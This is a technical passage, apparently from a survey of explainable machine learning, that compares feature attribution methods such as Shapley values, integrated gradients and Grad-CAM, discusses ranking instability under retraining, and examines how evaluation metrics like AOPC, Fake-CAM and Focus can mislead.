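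By their definition, an explanation is trivial if it rules out no model. An attention map is trivial in this sense for a reader who knows a network's attention layer and wants to learn about its head.

Other work suggests that rich models are only part of the difficulty. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that Shapley scores can mislead for regression models with bounded slopes, and that unsatisfactory scores arise for arbitrarily many Boolean classifiers. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one number per feature is inadequate even for very simple functions with a single correlation, and describes this starting point as the opposite of the one in Bilodeau and colleagues. It instead attributes scores to groups of features. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the pair can receive the whole score of 1, so the score does not have to be divided between the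 two features.

The other way to ask for less is to decide first which question the explanation should answer. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this, and show that evaluating the model repeatedly can then beat many attribution methods. For models A and B, one evaluation at $x = 1.1$ answers the question. A limit on the slope helps here, although it did not help the attribution. If no slope exceeds 1 in magnitude, eleven evaluations spaced 0.02 apart determine the score everywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 to within 0.01.

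This works when the question concerns a few features and the modified inputs make sense. It is less attractive for someone who does not yet know what to ask, and people often draw heat maps for that reason.

### When retraining reverses the ranking

The results so far concern one fixed model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens when one trains the model again. They prove that if features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking of the features can have three properties:

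- **Faithful:** it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attributions do.
- **Stable:** it is the same ranking for every model.
- **Complete:** it orders every pair of features. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the score.

If two sensors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always give almost the same reading, the models $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and $0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$ make nearly identical predictions, and training could produce either. From a zero baseline at the input $(1,1)$, integrated gradients and Shapley values give $(1.5, 0.5)$ for the first model and $(0.5, 1.5)$ for the second. A faithful ranking must put $x_1$ first for one model and $x_2$ first for the other, so it cannot be stable across training runs.

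The proof does not need the third property, completeness. Under the definition of faithfulness above, a ranking that allows ties still has to put each sensor above the other. Completeness matters only if faithfulness is weakened to mean that the ranking never reverses the model's order. A tie between the sensors is then both faithful and stable, and the only objection is that it leaves the pair undecided.

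The argument does not use linearity, so it applies to any method whose scores can be ranked, including Grad-CAM and attention maps. But it requires two models whose attributions rank the features differently. Caraker and colleagues derive the existence of such models from symmetry, because neither of two correlated columns in a table is privileged if one can swap them and retrain. This derivation does not extend to pixels, because a convolutional network with its pixels swapped is no longer a convolutional network, so for Grad-CAM the disagreement has to be observed.

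The theorem is also silent on whether the attributions are right. "Faithful" here means faithful to the numbers that the method produced, so a ranking can be perfectly faithful to an attention map that misdescribes the model. Nor is a change of ranking an error when the models really differ, and Caraker and colleagues say that their result is no criticism of Shapley values. The mistake is to read one model's ranking as a fact about the data. (Their introduction misstates the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Integrated gradients have both.)

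In 52 of 77 public datasets, at least one pair of correlated features switched order of importance in more than 10% of 20 retrained tree models. On a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 switched order 48% of the time. In that dataset, 37% of all pairs were unstable by the same 10% threshold, but this fell to 23% when every model was explained on the same test data. Correlation alone does not make a pair unstable. On a set of real loans with three correlated pairs, no pair was unstable, because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more.

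Explanations of small neural networks on the breast cancer data were unstable for 87% of pairs. Recomputing the explanations of a single network with fresh random samples produced instability in only 11%, so most of the instability came from retraining.

DASH, a proposed solution, averages the absolute Shapley values of many retrained models and reports near-ties as ties. In simulated data, averaging 25 models brought the rate of reversals below 1%. For the two tumour measurements, the rate was still 30% with 25 models. It was zero with 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so only one average was possible and no reversal could occur. DASH describes the training procedure rather than the deployed model, so a rejected applicant who asks about the deployed model still needs that model's own attribution.

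Caraker and colleagues offer evidence, which they call suggestive, that attention-based explanations are unstable. When they fine-tuned DistilBERT on movie comments with five random seeds, 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs changed order by attention weight. Adding random noise to the network's weights raised the figure to 88%, but such noise is much larger than the differences between training runs. Some instability is expected because very different attention weights can give the same output.

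*Signal or noise?* also found that attribution maps for electrocardiogram classifiers trained from different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the networks classified well. It cites implementation invariance as a reason to expect similar maps, but that property applies only to networks that compute the same function, and networks with similar accuracy can compute quite different functions.

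*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to the type of model. Among models trained on the same split of the data, attributions often disagreed between trees, linear models and neural networks that made equivalent predictions. Attributions agreed perfectly within each type except neural networks, whose variation the paper's theorem does not explain. Choosing a type of model for its accuracy therefore also affects which features an applicant is given as the reasons for a decision.

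## Comparing explanations from linear and nonlinear methods

When two methods explain the same prediction differently, the cause can be the network, the baseline, or a step inside one of the methods, such as rescaling. These causes are easiest to tell apart for linear methods, because we know when those methods have to agree.

### Where linear methods must agree

For a linear model with weights $w_i$, every method that is complete, sensitive and linear gives feature $i$ the attribution $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which is the gradient times the feature's change from the baseline. The three properties determine the attributions for any one-variable model, and a linear model is a sum of one-variable models. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with the same fixed baseline therefore agree on linear models.

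Explanations of the same model can differ if their baselines differ. Suppose a model computes an investor's capital as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ is \$100,000 and $x_2$ is \$1,000. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are \$105,000 and \$10,000. If the baseline is last year's position of \$90,000 and \$1,000, they are \$10,500 and \$0. Some programs average the score over the data instead of using a fixed baseline. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that for a linear model this is the same as using the average input as the baseline, provided that the program draws the absent features independently of the present ones.

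Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the result to smooth models by splitting the model into its tangent at some point $x_0$ and a remainder $R$, which contains all the curvature:

$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \phi(x, R)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The first term is the same for every complete, sensitive and linear method with this baseline, so it cancels when we subtract one method's explanation from another's. Any difference between them comes from the remainder. The previous section gave the bound on the remainder's attribution, $LdM/2$, where $d$ is the number of features, $M$ bounds the second derivatives and $L$ measures how strongly the attributions react to changes in the model's outputs. Two methods $A$ and $B$ can therefore differ by at most

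$$\frac{(L_A + L_B)\, d}{2}\, M$$

which is zero for a linear model.

The bound is loose. For the Shapley values of the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, $L$ is 2 and $M$ is 1, so the bound on their distance from gradient times input is 2. The actual distance, between $(1/2, 1/2)$ and $(1, 1)$, is 0.71. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, $d$ is about 150,000, so the formula is no use for predicting how much two heat maps will differ.

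Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that all such methods stay close to gradient times input and may share its faults, such as acting like an edge detector. This conclusion seems too strong for ordinary ReLU networks, because in experiments by Hesse and colleagues, integrated gradients nearly matched gradient times input only in networks without biases.

These methods can disagree only when features interact, so their disagreement does not measure a network's nonlinearity in general. The cancellation works for any sum of one-variable functions, however curved, because all these methods give such a sum the same attributions. For example, they agree on $100x_1^2 + x_2$ even though its $M$ is large. The features do interact in $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where Shapley values split the credit equally and integrated gradients give it all to the smaller feature.

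Disagreement between integrated gradients and Shapley values shows that a function has interactions, but agreement doesn't rule them out. For example, the methods agree on $x_1 x_2$, which is purely an interaction, because both split it equally between the two inputs.

### What rescaling and rectification add

Suppose a classifier's unscaled map over three image regions is $(4, 2, 0)$ for "husky" and $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$ for "wolf". The difference between them is $(3.6, 1.8, 0)$, so the first two regions are why the network prefers "husky". Dividing each map by its largest value for display turns both into $(1, 0.5, 0)$, and their difference becomes zero everywhere.

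Averaging rescaled maps across models causes the same problem. Suppose one network has the map $(4, 2, 0)$, another has the map $(0, 0.2, 0.4)$, and an ensemble averages their scores. If the method is linear before rescaling, the ensemble's map is $(2, 1.1, 0.2)$, which a program displays as $(1, 0.55, 0.1)$. The average of the two displayed maps is $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. Rescaling gave the second network's weak evidence the same weight as the first network's strong evidence, so in this average the ensemble appears to rely equally on all three regions.

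Rectification creates ties. It turns the aggregates $(3, -1, -5)$ into $(3, 0, 0)$, which hides that the third region counts more strongly against the class than the second. Ties also affect comparisons that use only the ranking. If 40 of the 196 cells in a Grad-CAM map are positive, the top 30%, or 59 cells, must include 19 cells with the value 0, and which ones are included depends on the sorting routine.

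The table assumes that each map has at least one positive value.

| What one compares | Rectified map | Map divided by its largest value | Map after min-max rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest position | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The order of all positions | Kept only among positive values | Kept | Kept |
| Whether a position raises or lowers the score | Lost for negative values | Kept | Lost |
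| The share of the positive total inside a region | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Sums, differences and averages of maps | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Feature rankings and top-$k$ overlap are the safest ways to compare a linear method with a nonlinear one. Any analysis that adds or subtracts explanation maps needs their signed, unscaled values.

People who use explanations at work already compare them mostly by the order of the features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation tools. 22 of them said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. 21 said explanations disagree when their top features differ, 19 when a top feature has a different sign, and 18 when the top features are in a different order. They typically looked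 at the top 5 to 10 features.

Numbers from some explanation methods are directly comparable. Integrated gradients and Shapley values computed for the same score and baseline divide the same total, so an attribution of 0.3 has the same unit in both. LIME and Shapley values are not directly comparable, because LIME returns regression coefficients while Shapley values add up to a total. All but one of the 25 held, because of this difference, that numbers from different methods are not directly comparable, which is too broad a conclusion.

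Krishna and colleagues turned the interviews into six measures of agreement. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of features that two explanations have in common among their top $k$:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Metrics such as feature agreement rank features by magnitude and ignore the sign, which treats rectified methods unfairly. For the attributions $(5, -4, 3, 1)$, the top two features are the first and the second. Rectification changes the attributions to $(5, 0, 3, 1)$, and the top two become the first and the third. The explanation and its rectified version therefore have a feature agreement of only 1/2. To compare a signed method with standard Grad-CAM, one should first set the signed method's negative values to zero or drop the rectification from Grad-CAM.

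In their experiments with six popular explanation methods on four datasets, the methods often disagreed, across several types of model and data. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one in each pair they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

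### Comparing through unrectified Grad-CAM

Fanale argues that rectification prevents a formal comparison of Grad-CAM with Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients, and proposes using the unrectified version for the comparison instead. Fanale calls this version a minimal linear representative of Grad-CAM because it omits only the one nonlinear step, but does not claim that it is the only possible linear representative.

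Unrectified and unscaled maps avoid the problems above, but even a linear version of Grad-CAM can disagree with other linear methods. Consider again one channel with activations $(2, 4)$ and a linear head with weights $(1, 0)$. If we treat the activations as the input and use zero activations as the baseline, every complete, sensitive and linear method gives $(2, 0)$, while unrectified Grad-CAM gives $(1, 2)$. The head has no interactions and the baselines match, so the disagreement comes entirely from Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients and is not evidence of interactions in the network.

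Unrectified HiResCAM gives $(2, 0)$ here, and for any linear head it agrees with integrated gradients and Shapley values on the activations. It is therefore a better basis for comparison at a layer followed by a linear head. If the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, HiResCAM and unrectified Grad-CAM give the same result, so the choice between them does not matter.

Comparing the methods also requires attributions to the same features. Integrated gradients usually explains pixels relative to a black image, while Grad-CAM explains grid cells, and a black image need not produce zero activations. Summing the pixel attributions under each grid cell is linear but does not remove the mismatch, because each cell's activations depend on pixels far outside its patch. Running integrated gradients on the activations themselves, from zero to their actual values, gives a cleaner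 comparison because both methods then explain the same head.

### Frameworks that cover several methods

Methods can also be compared without changing them, by finding a form that many of them share. Fanale describes two such frameworks that start from removing features, one by Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2021) and the other the additive decomposition by Gevaert and Saeys (2024) from the section on integral forms. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, treats explanations as simple models fitted near the input. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023), by Deng, Zou and colleagues, separates a model's output into effects of single features and effects of groups of features.

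| Framework | Common form | Methods it covers | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert and colleagues | Remove features and summarize how the model's behaviour changes | LIME, Shapley values and more than twenty others | No |
| Han and colleagues | Fit a simple model to the network in a neighbourhood | LIME, a sampling version of Shapley values, integrated gradients | Not among the methods Fanale lists |
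| Deng and colleagues | Give each feature a share of every effect | Fourteen, including Shapley values, integrated gradients and versions of LRP and DeepLIFT | Yes |
| Gevaert and Saeys | Split the model into additive parts with removal operators | Shapley, permutation, variance-based and higher-order methods | No |

Fanale attributes Grad-CAM's absence from the first framework to its rectification. That cannot be the whole reason, because even the unrectified version takes gradients at a single input rather than removing features. Fanale also counts integrated gradients among the methods that Covert and colleagues cover. This is doubtful because, as shown in the section on integral forms, no weighted sum of a model's outputs can reproduce integrated gradients for every model with two or more features.

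The framework of Gevaert and Saeys is broad, but it does not allow partial removal, because a removal operator must make the model completely independent of the removed features. Fanale's method moves features gradually from the baseline to the input, so it would fit only if the framework also represented the degree of each removal. The same seems true of integrated gradients.

Han and colleagues define an explanation as the model from a class $\mathcal{G}$ of simple models, such as linear ones, that best fits the network in a neighbourhood of the input $x_0$ under a chosen measure of error. Methods then differ mainly in the neighbourhood they use, and they prove that no choice is best everywhere. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any model in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve. Any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has a largest error of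 at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ in some other neighbourhood.

The proof takes the second neighbourhood to be the line segment from $x_0$ to the input where the explanation's error is largest. For example, let $f(x) = |x|$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 1, which is a network of two ReLUs. The best linear approximation is the constant 1/2, whose largest error is 1/2. At $x_0 = 0.5$, the explanation $g(x) = x$ is exact for every positive input, but its error grows along the segment from 0.5 to $-1$ and reaches 2 at $-1$.

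This "no free lunch" theorem makes no assumptions about the network, so it covers every method of this kind. However, the second neighbourhood may be irrelevant to the user. For example, a bank that asks only about incomes near the applicant's own is unaffected if the explanation fails at ten times that income. The theorem also places no limit on the explanation when $\mathcal{G}$ contains the network itself, because $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is then zero. For linear explanations, this happens when the network is linear, in which case the methods must agree anyway.

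**Taylor interactions.** Deng and colleagues expand the model around the baseline. Terms that contain one feature form that feature's independent effect, and terms that contain several features form interaction effects. They illustrate this with a model that recognizes study rooms:

$$f = 3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$$

Each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is not. With all three present, the score is 5. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects together have an interaction effect of 2. Shapley values give each object a third of the interaction, so the book gets $3 + 2/3$. Removing one object at a time gives each object the whole interaction, so the book gets 5 and the desk and the lamp get 2 each, for a total of 9.

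Explanation methods can be judged by three principles. A feature should receive all of its own independent effect, an interaction should be assigned only to the features that take part in it, and the shares of an interaction should add up to the whole. Shapley values, integrated gradients and the standard form of DeepLIFT satisfy all three. Removing one feature at a time violates the third, because it can count the same interaction more than once. For example, if it counts an interaction of 2 three times, the shares add up to 6.

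These principles limit which inputs may share an interaction but do not fix the size of each share. For example, the two networks from the section on integral forms compute the same function but get different DeepLIFT attributions, both of which satisfy the three principles. Raising $x_1$ alone from 0 to 3 raises the score by 2, raising $x_2$ alone from 0 to 1 does not change it, and raising both raises it by 1. So $x_1$ has an independent effect of 2, $x_2$ has none, and the interaction is $-1$. DeepLIFT gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for one network, which splits the interaction equally, and $(2, -1)$ for the other, which assigns it all to $x_2$.

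The framework covers so many methods because the shares may depend on the method in almost any way. LRP and Grad-CAM fit the framework, although several of their forms are not linear in the model, so fitting it does not imply that a method's maps can be added or subtracted. The framework also requires a model with a Taylor expansion, which a ReLU network does not have, so Deng and colleagues reason about smooth softplus networks instead.

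Fumagalli and colleagues connect the Taylor framework with feature removal. They prove that if the model equals its Taylor series, all of these effects can be computed from the model's scores with features set to the baseline. This lets them order methods by how much of the interactions each counts. The book's pure effect, with the other objects absent, is 3. Its Shapley value is 3.67, and its full effect, with the other objects present, is 5. All three numbers can be correct because they measure the book's effect with different sets of other objects present.

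Deng and colleagues' earlier Taylor framework used a different set of principles, including low approximation error and an unbiased baseline. Methods that followed more of these principles tended to perform better on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs. Checking a claim like this requires a way to score explanations.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes features in order of their attributions and records how the score falls. If the attributions are right, removing the top features should lower it quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the features back. Testers often report the average drop over all $N$ steps, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

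$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ f(x) - f\big(x \text{ without the first } i \text{ features in the order}\big) \Big]$$

Researchers who work with text measure how much a model's output drops as features are removed. They call this drop comprehensiveness when the most important features are removed first, and sufficiency when the least important are removed first. Better explanations have higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency.

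The formula depends only on the order of the attributions, so the maps $(4, 2, 0)$, $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$ and $(100, 1, -50)$ all get the same result. This makes the test convenient for comparing linear with nonlinear methods, since rescaling cannot affect it. But it cannot detect a wrong sign or magnitude that leaves the order unchanged. Tied positions in a rectified map are also ordered arbitrarily.

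Insertion tests are not independent evidence either, because inserting the 10 most important of 100 features leaves the same input as deleting the 90 least important. If a test runs through all the features, inserting them in one order is the same test as deleting them in the reverse order.

AOPC is also unsuitable for comparing explanations of different networks. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this by finding the lowest and highest possible AOPC for four small models, each of which outputs 1 when all four features are 1. They computed these values from the known correct attributions for the two linear models and searched all possible feature orders for the other two.

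| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| $0.7\,(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.6 |
| $0.7\,(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The correct attributions reach a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.9 for the second. The second value is higher because the second model concentrates its weight on one feature, so its score falls faster as features are removed, not because the explanation is more faithful. In the last two models, the difference comes from the interactions. With "and", removing one feature of a pair eliminates the pair's whole effect, while with "or" the effect remains until both features are removed.

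The highest possible AOPC varies as much between trained networks. On the same short restaurant reviews, it was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so an explanation that scores 0.25 is nearly as good as possible for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared AOPC scores across models.

Their remedy is to place the score between the two limits for that model and input:

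$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

The correct attributions for both linear models now get a comprehensiveness of 1. Trying every order is feasible only for very short texts. For longer ones, beam search builds up orders step by step and keeps only the best few. Keeping five orders was enough for most datasets, but one set of news texts needed 1,000. A text of 512 tokens took about 10 minutes on one GPU.

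One study compared rankings of twelve language models and eight explanation methods before and after normalization, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings. For the methods, τ was between 0.81 and 0.99, but for the models it was as low as 0.25 for comprehensiveness and 0.43 for sufficiency. We should expect the method rankings to be stable, because for a fixed model and input, normalization subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by another, which cannot change which method does better. It can change a method's rank only through the average over many inputs, where it gives more weight to inputs whose two limits are close together.

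Normalization does not remove all differences between models. On long restaurant reviews, the best method had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model combines its features in ways that the explanation methods do not assume, but they did not test this.

A second limitation is that the upper bound comes from searching for the order of removing features that makes the score fall fastest. Because this search is itself an explanation method, a normalized score measures how closely a method imitates it, which favors methods that remove features over those that use gradients.

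### A map that ignores the class

Image benchmarks have the same problem with differences between networks. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method whose map is 1 everywhere except at the top-left pixel, where it is 0. The paper compares Fake-CAM with real methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

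On VGG-16, Fake-CAM had a nearly perfect Average Drop of 0.15%, because multiplying the image by Fake-CAM's map changes only one pixel. The best real method had an Average Drop of 26%.

A poor explanation is less likely to score well on deletion and insertion. The table shows the area under each curve of the class's probability, in percent, so lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

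| Network | Grad-CAM, deletion | Grad-CAM, insertion | Fake-CAM, deletion | Fake-CAM, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 11.1 | 19.6 | 32.9 | 35.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 13.4 | 41.5 | 31.1 | 33.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.5 | 48.5 | 38.1 | 38.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 18.7 | 47.5 | 43.7 | 41.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 20.7 | 50.3 | 41.7 | 43.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 20.5 | 61.0 | 48.9 | 46.8 |

Fake-CAM uses the same map for every network, yet its deletion score ranges from 31 to 49, so the range must come from the networks. A network that stays confident when part of the image is missing gets a larger area under the curve on both tests, whatever the map. For the same reason, Grad-CAM looks best on VGG-16 by deletion and worst by insertion, so neither column shows that Grad-CAM explains one network better than another.

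On VGG-16, Grad-CAM did worse than Fake-CAM on insertion, although Fake-CAM gives nearly all pixels the same score and the program must insert them in an arbitrary order. VGG-16 is the only one of the six networks without global average pooling before its last layer, and Grad-CAM can credit the wrong positions in such networks. The experiment does not show that this caused the result.

### Tests that keep more than the order

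Some tests use the values of the attributions. Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced, removes random sets of $n$ features and measures the correlation between the change in score and the sum of the removed attributions. Multiplying all the attributions by a positive number does not change this correlation. Adding a constant to each attribution does not change it either, because every set contains $n$ features and so every sum shifts by the same amount. Sensitivity-n therefore gives the same result for a signed map and its min-max rescaled version. Rectification does affect the result. If a feature has an attribution of $-5$, removing it raises the score by 5, but the rectified map predicts no change.

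Other tests rectify attributions by counting only the positive ones. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) combines four photographs into a mosaic, two from the class to explain and two from other classes. Its Focus score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two photographs of the right class, so a map that ignores the class scores about 0.5. Grad-CAM and LRP did reliably well across several networks and datasets, while explanations from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients hardly depended on the class.

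Arias-Duart and colleagues set negative attributions to zero before they compute the Focus score, which may explain part of the result. Suppose integrated gradients give the pixels of the two right photographs positive attributions that sum to $6$ and negative ones that sum to $-1$, and give those of the other two $+5$ and $-5$. The right photographs then account for the entire rise of 5 in the class score, because the attributions of the others cancel out. But the Focus score is only $6/(6+5)$, or 0.55. Grad-CAM is less affected, because it adds up positive and negative contributions over channels before it rectifies. A fairer test for signed methods would add up the attributions within each photograph first.

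### A benchmark of fourteen methods

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, scored 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using more than a dozen measures, including deletion, insertion and sensitivity-n. On each dataset, they used 256 correctly classified images to check whether each method did significantly better than a random attribution map.

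On the digits and other small images, most methods beat the random map on nearly every measure. On most of the larger images, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from sampled sets of features, did better on some measures. DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP (an average of DeepLIFT attributions over many baselines) and expected gradients (the same average for integrated gradients) did better on others. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP also did clearly better on a test that pastes a patch into the image to fool the network and checks whether the map marks the patch.

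Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the two groups differ in how coarse their maps are. Grad-CAM enlarges a small grid, and their version of KernelSHAP gives one value to each segment of the image, while the other three methods produce fine-grained maps. One of their results fits this poorly. In a detailed comparison on ImageNet, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most measures but clearly lost on two, including the one that removes whole segments instead of single pixels. They had expected methods that find regions to do well on that measure.

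Both groups in the benchmark contain linear and nonlinear methods. KernelSHAP, which is linear in the model if the segments and sampled sets are fixed, is grouped with the nonlinear Grad-CAM. Expected gradients are also linear but are grouped with DeepLIFT, which is nonlinear. A method's place in the benchmark is therefore a poor indicator of whether its maps can be added or subtracted.

Scores for an explanation depend on how pixels are removed. Gevaert and colleagues replaced pixels with the dataset's average value, a blurred version of the surroundings, or random values. On ImageNet, deletion scores with average and with blurred pixels had a rank correlation of 0.87. For insertion, the correlation between average and random pixels was only 0.54. Different measures generally correlated weakly with one another even when they removed pixels in the same way. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement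 Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) cites other researchers who found the same and concluded that the measures capture different aspects of an explanation.

The ranking also changed with the dataset. DeepSHAP takes much more computation than DeepLIFT, and on ImageNet it gave the better explanation for 60% to 80% of the images on most measures. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better for a majority of images on almost every measure. Gevaert and colleagues therefore advise running a small benchmark on one's own data, with measures that rank the methods consistently across images and do not duplicate one another.

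They also suggest that combining maps from the two groups might give more information than either alone. Fanale cites this as a motivation for GRALIS. But Fanale's proposed future test would compare GRALIS on these measures only with two limiting versions of itself, not with methods from the two groups.
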